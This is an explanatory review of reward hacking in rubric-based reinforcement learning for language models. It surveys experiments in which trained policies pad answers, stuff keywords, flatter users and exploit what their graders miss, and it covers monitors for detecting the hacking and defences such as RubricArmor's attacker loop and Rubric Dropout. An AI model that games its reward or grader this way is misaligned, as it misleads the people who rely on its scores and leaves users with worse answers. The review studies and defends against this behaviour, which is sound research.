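Researchers can also use CHERRL to test methods for detecting hacking, because they know when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs, which contain the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores but don't list the bonus separately. The agent compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs at different steps, and narrows down when it began to rise sharply.

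With Qwen3.5-plus as its model, the agent detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the change was so gradual that the reference onset is uncertain by more than 100 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also raised an alert in every run, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the model it used. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and giving it the scores didn't help. A warm closing phrase, for example, looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly all of them.

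The agent costs only about five cents a run, but the test conditions were favorable. Each run had a single bias that left a visible trace, such as a repeated phrase. An answer that gives the dose but omits the daily maximum has no such phrase to count. The researchers also report results only for runs in which hacking occurred, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

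## Why can answers get worse when the criteria are graded correctly?

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the Scale AI experiments, made fairly few mistakes, and the medical policy trained with it kept nearly all of its gains on HealthBench. Yet the three models of the reference panel usually preferred the original model's answers to that policy's when they compared them without seeing the rubrics, so grader error can't be the whole reason answers get worse.

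The rubrics may leave out important faults, so the policy loses no reward by committing them. Or they may contain the right criteria but combine them badly, so that easy points make up for a serious failure. A developer would address the first problem by adding criteria and the second by changing the scoring formula.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al.) compares the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical prompts. Judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The same three models judged both times, so the reversal comes from what they were asked to look for.

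The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and all three judges agreed on the direction of the main changes. A better grader helps. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, overall quality fell more than twice as much in medicine and about five times as much in science than with the better grader.

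The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Judges had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it puts a policy that has learned to write more at a disadvantage. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on the same medical prompts and judged the results with the same instructions. One of their policies beat the untrained model in only 20.7 percent of comparisons under these instructions, but in 88.6 percent under instructions from a different paper. They didn't repeat this check for the policy trained with an ordinary weighted sum, which had won 3.1 percent under the original instructions. So judging without a rubric isn't neutral either, and the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

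### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what they reward. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2 percent of the weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6 percent, and the rest fit neither group. Nearly half of the total weight was for specific statements, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Criteria on whether the answer's content is correct, such as that it contains no medically incorrect statements, carried 3.6 percent. The fever rubric is unusually strict by comparison, because avoiding aspirin accounts for 31 percent of its weight.

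If a criterion asks for at least three symptoms, a policy can list ten and get full credit even if two of them are wrong.

Training changed the answers accordingly. The share of presence-based criteria the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its score on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. A policy can add these to almost any medical answer. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

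Over the course of training, answers to the same prompt that met more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more wrong ones (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with the score. The policy seems to have produced more false claims because it made many more claims overall, not because each claim was more likely to be wrong.

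This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria to see whether the decline would go away. On HealthBench, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and they link this milder decline to HealthBench's better balance of criteria (76.1 percent presence-based and 22.5 percent absence-based). That link is doubtful. They tested the same policy, which had trained on other rubrics, and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's criteria couldn't have affected the result. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

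Ryu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and another requiring every claim to be correct. The trained policy's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1 percent to 4.3 percent. Raising the weights of the existing absence-based criteria brought it to 8.5 percent. If missing criteria were the only problem, adding them should have raised the win rate more.

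### Easy points for a hard failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Under the fever rubric, for example, Answer A covers the emergency signs and the dosing but recommends aspirin, and it scores 0.59. Answer B gives the right dose, suggests fluids and rest, and avoids aspirin, but doesn't tell the parent when to go to hospital. It misses the only Essential criterion but still earns 1.9 of the 2.9 points, or 0.66.

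Answer B scores higher than answer A even though the grader marked every criterion correctly. Training on this reward doesn't particularly favor learning the emergency signs first. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning needed to judge whether a patient needs urgent care, but it can easily add a reminder to drink fluids. On a rubric with thirty criteria, it can earn many points from reminders like this.

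To measure the effect, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GRPO, in three runs, and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training and cover, for instance, whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

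Repeat runs with more saved checkpoints showed that appropriateness fell early in training, from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A reply fails one of them if its emergency referral is so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The policy's reply may well have included the right advice, but a worried parent would have had to read several pages to find it.

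The reward favored superficial mentions even before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower it at all. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of removing the recommendation and adding the test are too small to matter.

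### Length, drift and the grader

A weighted sum isn't the only thing that could have caused the collapse. The researchers tried several other changes and kept the sum.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
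| Strong penalty for drifting from the starting model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42 percent barely helped, but this didn't fully test the effect of length because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. However, policies trained with other ways of combining the criteria wrote longer answers than these and scored higher, so length alone can't be the cause.

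The drift (KL) penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning. The gain in coverage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. Weaker penalties left appropriateness between 26 and 28.

The collapse also appeared with a different judge. GPT-5.6-luna graded much more harshly than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it too gave the trained policy less than half the untrained model's score (14.4 against 33.7).

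These checks changed the model that scored the finished policies but not the grader used in training, Doubao-mini, so some of the collapse may be the grader error described in the previous section. Coverage rose 17.7 points when scored by Doubao-lite, a close relative of the training grader, but only 5.5 when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Appropriateness fell 8.2 points under Doubao-lite and 28.1 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of all the physicians' positive criteria that Doubao-lite marked as met and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as unmet rose from 27.5 percent for the untrained model's answers to about 45 percent for the trained policy's. That looks a lot like a policy learning what its grader misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grading is also imperfect, though, since it agrees with physicians slightly less often than they agree with each other.

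### Grouping criteria that belong together

The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only when the answer meets all of them. Suppose the emergency signs and the dosing form a group worth 1.7, and the fluids and the aspirin warning form another worth 1.2. Answer A meets both criteria in the first group, so its score stays at 1.7/2.9, or 0.59. Answer B gives the right dose but omits the emergency signs, so it gets no credit for that group. It keeps only the 1.2 for the fluids and the aspirin warning, and its score falls from 0.66 to 0.41.

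The result depends on how the criteria are grouped. Answer A still recommends aspirin to a toddler. If the emergency signs criterion were grouped with the aspirin criterion, and the dosing criterion with the fluids criterion, answer A would score 0 and answer B would score 1.0/2.9, or 0.34. Both answers have a dangerous fault, and the grouping formula does not measure which fault is worse.

Grouping also changes what a policy gains by learning one more thing. If an answer meets criterion i with probability p_i, and the criteria are independent, the effect on the expected reward is

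$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_{\ell} W_\ell} \prod_{\substack{j \in I_k \\ j \neq i}} p_j$$

Here I_k is the group that contains the criterion and W_k is the group's total weight. Under the plain sum, adding the correct dose always raises the reward by 0.7/2.9, or 0.24. If the dose is grouped with the emergency signs, adding it raises the reward by 0.12 on average when the policy gives those signs in 20 percent of its answers, and by 0.53 when it gives them in 90 percent. Grouping therefore reduces the reward for isolated facts and makes the last missing piece of a nearly complete group the most valuable thing to learn.

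In the paper's full method, ProRubric, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups before training and rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels all credit for the group regardless of what else the answer contains. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups: recognizing an emergency (with a weight of 59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the likely tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer gets no credit for the group on causes if it offers only harmless explanations.

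| How the criteria become a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, with the criteria's wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. Asking the grader for one overall rating did as well as ProRubric and was much simpler. This fits the results of Gunjal and colleagues, whose policies also did better with a single rating than with a sum.

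None of these policies came close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the group scores, so a policy can make up for failing one group by completing the others. In the car-accident example, an answer that fails the emergency group can still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75 percent. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters.

The paper describes the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the rubric criteria, but its own comparison suggests the trade-off is avoidable. A model trained only to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates, reached 66.3 on appropriateness. It also matched ProRubric on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, though it got worse at MedQA, a medical exam. Evidently, answers chosen with a summed rubric can teach a model good habits,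 and the harm came from optimizing a policy against that sum for hundreds of steps.

Other researchers have raised related objections to adding up criterion scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models to answer questions about images, and set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a sum ignores how criteria depend on each other. For example, an answer could earn points for explaining how to take a drug that the patient shouldn't be taking. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, argue that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence if the grader scores some more decisively than others. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* trains on one class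 of criteria at a time, so that completeness can't make up for poor accuracy. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 0.690 to 0.716, but that score is itself a weighted average, so it may not reveal the problem the method is meant to solve.

### Which explanation fits better

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats its grouping experiment as proof that aggregation is at fault, since the wording of the criteria stayed the same. But the experiment also changed how the criteria were graded. The grader read a whole group at once and gave a single verdict, instead of judging each criterion separately and leaving a formula to combine the verdicts. A grader that evaluates several requirements together may detect that the important advice is buried, which isn't relevant when it checks for one fact at a time. Requiring every criterion to hold doesn't seem essential, because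 a version that gave partial credit for each group did just as well (36.3).

ProRubric's failure clauses also add new criteria. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer lowered its ProRubric score by 5.8 points but didn't lower its weighted-sum score, because no criterion prohibited the test. Prohibiting something the original rubric never mentioned fills in a missing criterion, even if the developer writes the prohibition into a group's description.

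The most useful evidence is in the paper's appendix. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

| How the criteria become a reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised appropriateness by 8.2 points under the sum, almost as much as regrouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the total gain to 17.1 points, close to the 19.0 expected if the two repairs worked independently. Both explanations are therefore needed, but even with both repairs the policy scored 11 points below the untrained model. The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of ProRubric because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Developers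 who don't already know what their rubrics are missing can expect a smaller gain.

Weight may partly explain why one added criterion helped so much here when two did so little for Ryu and colleagues. The appropriateness criterion weighed as much as an average ProRubric group, so for a prompt with four groups it made up a fifth of the total. The criteria also differed in how easy they were to meet. A 9,000-character answer will almost never meet a criterion that requires every part to be necessary. If all the answers to a prompt fail that criterion, it provides no training signal for GRPO.

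Ryu and colleagues got a much larger effect from the same two qualities when they measured them sentence by sentence. They calculated the share of an answer's sentences that were both necessary and correct, then combined it with the rubric score using a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either number is low. The win rate rose to 44.0 percent. This gain may not be due to the change in aggregation alone, because the new method also measured the qualities more finely and gave much more weight to avoiding bad content.

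They also tested a plain average, in a version that judged more carefully which sentences were necessary. GPT-5.4 judged 55.3 percent of the resulting policy's sentences both necessary and correct, compared with 53.2 percent under the harmonic mean and 25.5 percent under the ordinary rubric reward. So a sum can suppress padding and errors if they are measured finely and given enough weight. Coverage was lower, though, at 26.2 percent compared with 32.5 percent under the harmonic mean, because a sum lets cleaner sentences make up for missing content, just as it lets extra content make up for padding and errors.

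These experiments suggest that what the rubric leaves unmeasured matters at least as much as the formula for combining scores. A weighted sum becomes dangerous mainly when almost everything in it rewards adding material. The formula then determines how much of one quality the policy can give up for another.

### Why writing and dialogue held up

The collapse in medicine didn't happen in every domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, and graded 200 answers from each on four general criteria. An answer should deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid unnecessary or repeated material, and separate well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how much the scores changed with training, and how many points the weighted sum gave before training for naming an item and for adding substantial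 unrequested material.

| Task | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Points for naming an item | Points for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical rubrics contain many criteria that a policy can meet by mentioning something, so both kinds of addition raise the score substantially. Science criteria often require a derivation, such as calculating a threshold energy, so naming the concept isn't enough. The science policy's answers still got worse because longer explanations earned points.

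In dialogue, naming an item added about a third as much reward as in medicine. Most of the 7.1-point fall came from the criterion on unnecessary material, so the answers became more padded. Judges comparing whole answers without a rubric still preferred the trained policy more often than the untrained one. Extra material in a casual conversation may be annoying, but it rarely hides anything as urgent as an instruction to go to hospital.

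Writing doesn't fit this explanation. The rubrics rewarded unrequested material almost as much as in medicine, yet the policy improved on every reported measure. The researchers wondered whether writing policies work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. In a follow-up test, they added the same amount of material both ways, and its position made little difference to the reward. They don't settle on a cause. One plausible reason is that a story or an essay often benefits from more detail, so the rubric rewards something closer to what a reader wants. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, at 38.9, which left more room to improve.

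The comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of its rubrics, because the science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and included negative weights, while the others had between 27 and 32 positive criteria. The number of criteria could also help explain why the small run by Rao and Callison-Burch produced shorter answers with a higher score. Their instruction-following rubrics averaged about seven expert-written criteria, so the model had fewer separate criteria to meet by adding material.

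### What the safety classes suggest

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards used versions of both repairs. Most of its propositions for a hard refusal described faults, so padding lowered the score. Its classes worked like ProRubric's groups.

Mu and colleagues used the classes, but points could still offset each other in the total reward, so they also fitted the weights to ranked examples. ProRubric has no equivalent step. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, so the group on possible causes counts twice as much as the one on recognizing an emergency.

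A natural way to correct this would be to fit the group weights to ranked answers. For the fever question, physicians could rank a few answers like A and B, and the fit would show how much weight the emergency signs need. The physicians would first have to agree on how much a missing warning matters compared with a wrong dose. OpenAI's safety policy had already settled this kind of question for refusals.

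## Which defences against rubric hacking have been tested?

Fitting group weights to physicians' rankings is still only a proposal, but researchers have tested several other defences. Some repair the rubric before training, some change how its criteria count towards the reward, and some write new criteria as the policy changes. It is hard to tell whether any of them work, because a defence judged with the grader and rubric used in training can look successful when the policy has merely found a new way to exploit them. A convincing test uses a different grader or a different rubric, and preferably both.

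### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes in rubrics before the policy can exploit them. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France covers only the city's name, so an answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor starts with a rubric written by a language model. An attacker model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. The attack succeeds if the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, confirms a serious fault. For the fever rubric, the attacker might cover all four criteria and then tell the parent to put the toddler in an ice bath. A repair model rewrites the rubric, and the new version replaces the old one only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the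 changes. The loop ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

The researchers first tested the rubrics without training a policy. On nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, accuracy at picking that answer was 77.1 percent with the repaired rubrics and 70.1 percent with the first drafts. It was 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing answers, and 72.8 percent when it wrote answers but didn't try to make them bad. On one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so the gain doesn't come from longer rubrics.

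The best of the other methods they compared was *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a reward's mistakes matter most among high-scoring answers, because training moves the policy toward those answers. Its method therefore has a language model compare several good answers and write criteria that separate the best from the rest, much like RubricHub's difficulty evolution.

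The RubricArmor team trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 WildChat requests with each kind of rubric. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The HealthBench-Hard scores use the team's own averaging, so they aren't comparable with scores from other papers.

| Rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
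| First drafts | 32.9 | 30.2 | 29.6 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
| RubricArmor | 39.6 | 33.6 | 32.2 |

*Chasing the Tail* loses its small lead on AlpacaEval once the scores are corrected for length. On HealthBench-Hard's communication criteria, all three policies dropped by 0.3 to 1.5 points with *Chasing the Tail*'s rubrics and improved by 2.5 to 3.6 points with RubricArmor's. One possible reason is that *Chasing the Tail* compares good answers, which mostly reveals more things to include, while every successful attack in RubricArmor reveals a fault to rule out.

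The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria had no part in the training rubrics, so the HealthBench results are fair outside evidence that the policies improved, but weaker evidence about hacking. GPT-4.1 judged the results and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini graded the training, so the two models may make the same mistakes. The team also reports scores only for finished policies, so readers can't tell whether quality ever fell while the reward rose. The researchers call their evidence on hacking indirect and warn that a mistake by the quality judge can end up in the rubric.

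### Rubicon's veto and defence rubric

Early in Rubicon's training, Huang and colleagues collected answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a defence rubric that they applied in all later stages. The published version targets two habits, praising the user's question and praising the answer itself. "This is a great question" counts as praising the question, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" doesn't, because it praises the field.

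Rubicon's veto option gives an answer with either habit a score of zero, however good the rest of it is. In the fever example, a veto on recommending aspirin would cut Answer A's score from 0.59 to 0. The drawback is that a single wrong verdict also reduces a good answer's reward to zero. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as deterministic, but the published version is a set of instructions for a language model, so it can make such mistakes.

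They report that the defence stopped sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, and that they could then train for longer, but they give no figures. A steadier reward is also poor evidence by itself, because the reward could also be steady while the policy uses a trick that the filter misses. One example is the invented trek through the Alps, which praises neither the question nor the answer.

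### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, by Yang and colleagues at Scale AI (a different team from RubricArmor's), keeps the rubric's wording but ignores a random subset of each prompt's criteria at each training step. It usually drops about 30 or 50 percent of them and always keeps at least three. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The grader still judges every criterion in a single call, so grading takes no more compute than before.

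Under a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" earns reward at every step. Under dropout it earns reward only some of the time. Let u be an answer's lead over its group before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. If each criterion disappears independently with probability f, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

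where w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers each lead by 1 point under the full rubric, one through a single criterion and the other through four criteria that contribute 0.25 each. With f = 0.5, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The push toward the one-criterion answer is less reliable, which should slow the learning of narrow tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

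Their test is the most independent described here, because both the grader and the criteria differed from those in training. They repeated their ordinary GPT-4o-mini runs with dropout, and also with smaller Qwen3 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the reference grader, on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, for science. The table shows the average scores Claude gave between steps 400 and 600.

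| Model size | Subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline. The 8B science policy fell 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5 without dropout, and 16.4 points from a peak of 69.8 with 50 percent dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a far better policy than the dropout runs had late in training. Dropout therefore helps most when developers don't know when to stop training, and a good stopping signal, such as the self-internalization gap, might work better.

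The policies also exploited the grader somewhat less with 50 percent dropout, though most of the undeserved credit remained. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 40.4 to 37.2 percent for the 8B medical policy, and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent for the science policy.

Some of the gains could be chance, because almost every setting had only one run. The exception is the 4B medical policy with 50 percent dropout, which the researchers trained twice. One run scored 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The medical gains at the other sizes are all smaller than this 3.1-point difference. The 7-point gain in science at 8B is less likely to be chance.

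Dropout works less well when two criteria reward the same thing, because 50 percent dropout hides both only about a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides them together, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the 4B medical policy, but in the other pair of runs for that policy, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

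Hiding criteria at random is also risky when one of them concerns safety. If dropout hides the aspirin criterion, Answer A scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt some criteria, but they didn't test this.

### New criteria from pairs of answers

Dropout can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't cover. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training to catch them. In one of its examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid still gets full marks.

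At each step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. It lists the differences, turns those that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the prompt's human-written rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect training:

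$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here g_U is the update the complete set of criteria would produce, and g_R is the update from the criteria in the rubric. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. Halving that weight halves the largest possible error. The bound doesn't cover grader error, because the derivation assumes the grader's verdicts are correct.

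The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. They used general prompts for the first three tests in the table and expert science and mathematics prompts for GPQA-Diamond. The "universal criterion" is the one Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
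| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written, fixed | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With the universal criterion | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

None of these tests uses the training rubrics, and GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the evidence is fairly independent. On AlpacaEval, the 8.6-point gain over fixed rubrics falls to only 2.4 points after correcting for length, and the universal criterion does almost as well without comparisons during training. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about four questions out of 198. The Arena-Hard result is the strongest evidence that the extra work is worthwhile.

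The comparisons seem to uncover padding, since some of the new criteria require an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". But the scores measure answer quality, not how often the policy exploited the grader with or without the new criteria.

### Evolving rubrics for research reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to deep research, in which a model searches the web and writes a long report with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes criteria that stay in place throughout. During training, it reads all the policy's answers to the question and the policy's search findings, then writes further criteria. Positive criteria reward useful facts or strengths that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative ones penalize bad habits, such as copying a source word for word so that the citation matches perfectly.

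The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3, first learned to imitate GPT-5's research. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, which are separate from the training rubrics. But reinforcement learning also rewarded format, searching and citations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evolving criteria.

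To limit the amount of grading, DR Tulu keeps only the evolving criteria on which scores differ most between answers to the same question, and discards any on which all the answers score the same. This suits GRPO, but it could also let bad behaviour return after training has removed it. For example, once the policy stops copying, every answer passes the criterion against copying, so DR Tulu discards it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

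Another reason for caution comes from the Rubric Dropout experiments, where the late medical score was 27.0 when Yang and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. They suspect that this weighting puts the most pressure on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. They used a simplified version of a different method, POW3R, in a single run, so the result may not carry over to DR Tulu.

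### Remembering earlier failures

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of what went wrong earlier in training. GPT-OSS-120B scores each answer and writes a diagnosis that includes any signs of reward hacking. GPT-5.1 summarizes the diagnoses, reads the last four summaries, searches the record for similar problems, and then revises the rubric if needed. It can add a criterion against a bad behaviour or raise the standard once the policy meets the old one. This process runs alongside training and adds about 5 percent to the total time, but it uses about 2.7 million tokens per step.

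The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps and compared four ways of using a rubric.

| Rubric | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, never changed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 80.6 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 | 80.7 |
| Final version, used from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 81.3 |
| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 | 81.6 |

The third row shows a new run that used the final rubric from a full AMARIS run without changing it. It did nearly as well as continuous revision, so most of the benefit came from the rubric's final content rather than from revising it during the run. This is encouraging for methods like RubricArmor that finish the rubric in advance. It also suggests that a developer could run AMARIS once and reuse the rubric, although Wu and colleagues caution that a rubric may transfer imperfectly to other model families because they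 can fail in different ways.

The gains on GPQA-Diamond and IFEval don't depend on a language model's judgment, but the evidence about hacking does. Padding was the main problem in 31 of the step summaries from the first 80 steps of three runs, and in 4 from the last 80. Keyword stuffing fell from 12 to 5, with a small rise along the way. These counts are based on diagnoses by the training grader, which would miss any trick that fools it, and there are no matching counts for a run with a fixed rubric. GPT-5.4 rated the final rubrics' resistance to exploitation at 8.1 out of 10, up from 5.8 for the first versions, but it did so by reading the rubrics, not by training a policy against them.

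### Which problem each defence addresses

| Defence | Mainly addresses | Best independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Physicians' criteria on HealthBench-Hard |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Missing criteria that separate good answers | The same test, run by the RubricArmor team |
| Rubicon's veto and defence rubric | Known tricks | None reported separately |
| Rubric Dropout | Grader error | A stronger grader and new criteria, throughout training |
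| Online rubric elicitation | Missing criteria | An answer key, and judges without the training rubric |
| DR Tulu | Missing criteria | Four outside benchmarks, for the whole training stage |
| AMARIS | Missing criteria and known tricks | An answer key and a program |

Most of these methods change the rubric but still assume that the grader will apply it correctly, an assumption that is weakest on difficult subjects. Rezaei and colleagues compared several graders with human verdicts and found them less accurate on expert prompts than on general ones, averaging 0.77 against 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Extra criteria can do harm if the grader can't judge them, as Li and colleagues found when they added penalties to RubricHub. RubricArmor may help a little, because it requires each criterion to state the facts needed to check it. Of the defences in the table, only Rubric Dropout has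 been tested by measuring undeserved credit directly. It reduced that credit much less than switching to a more accurate grader did in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

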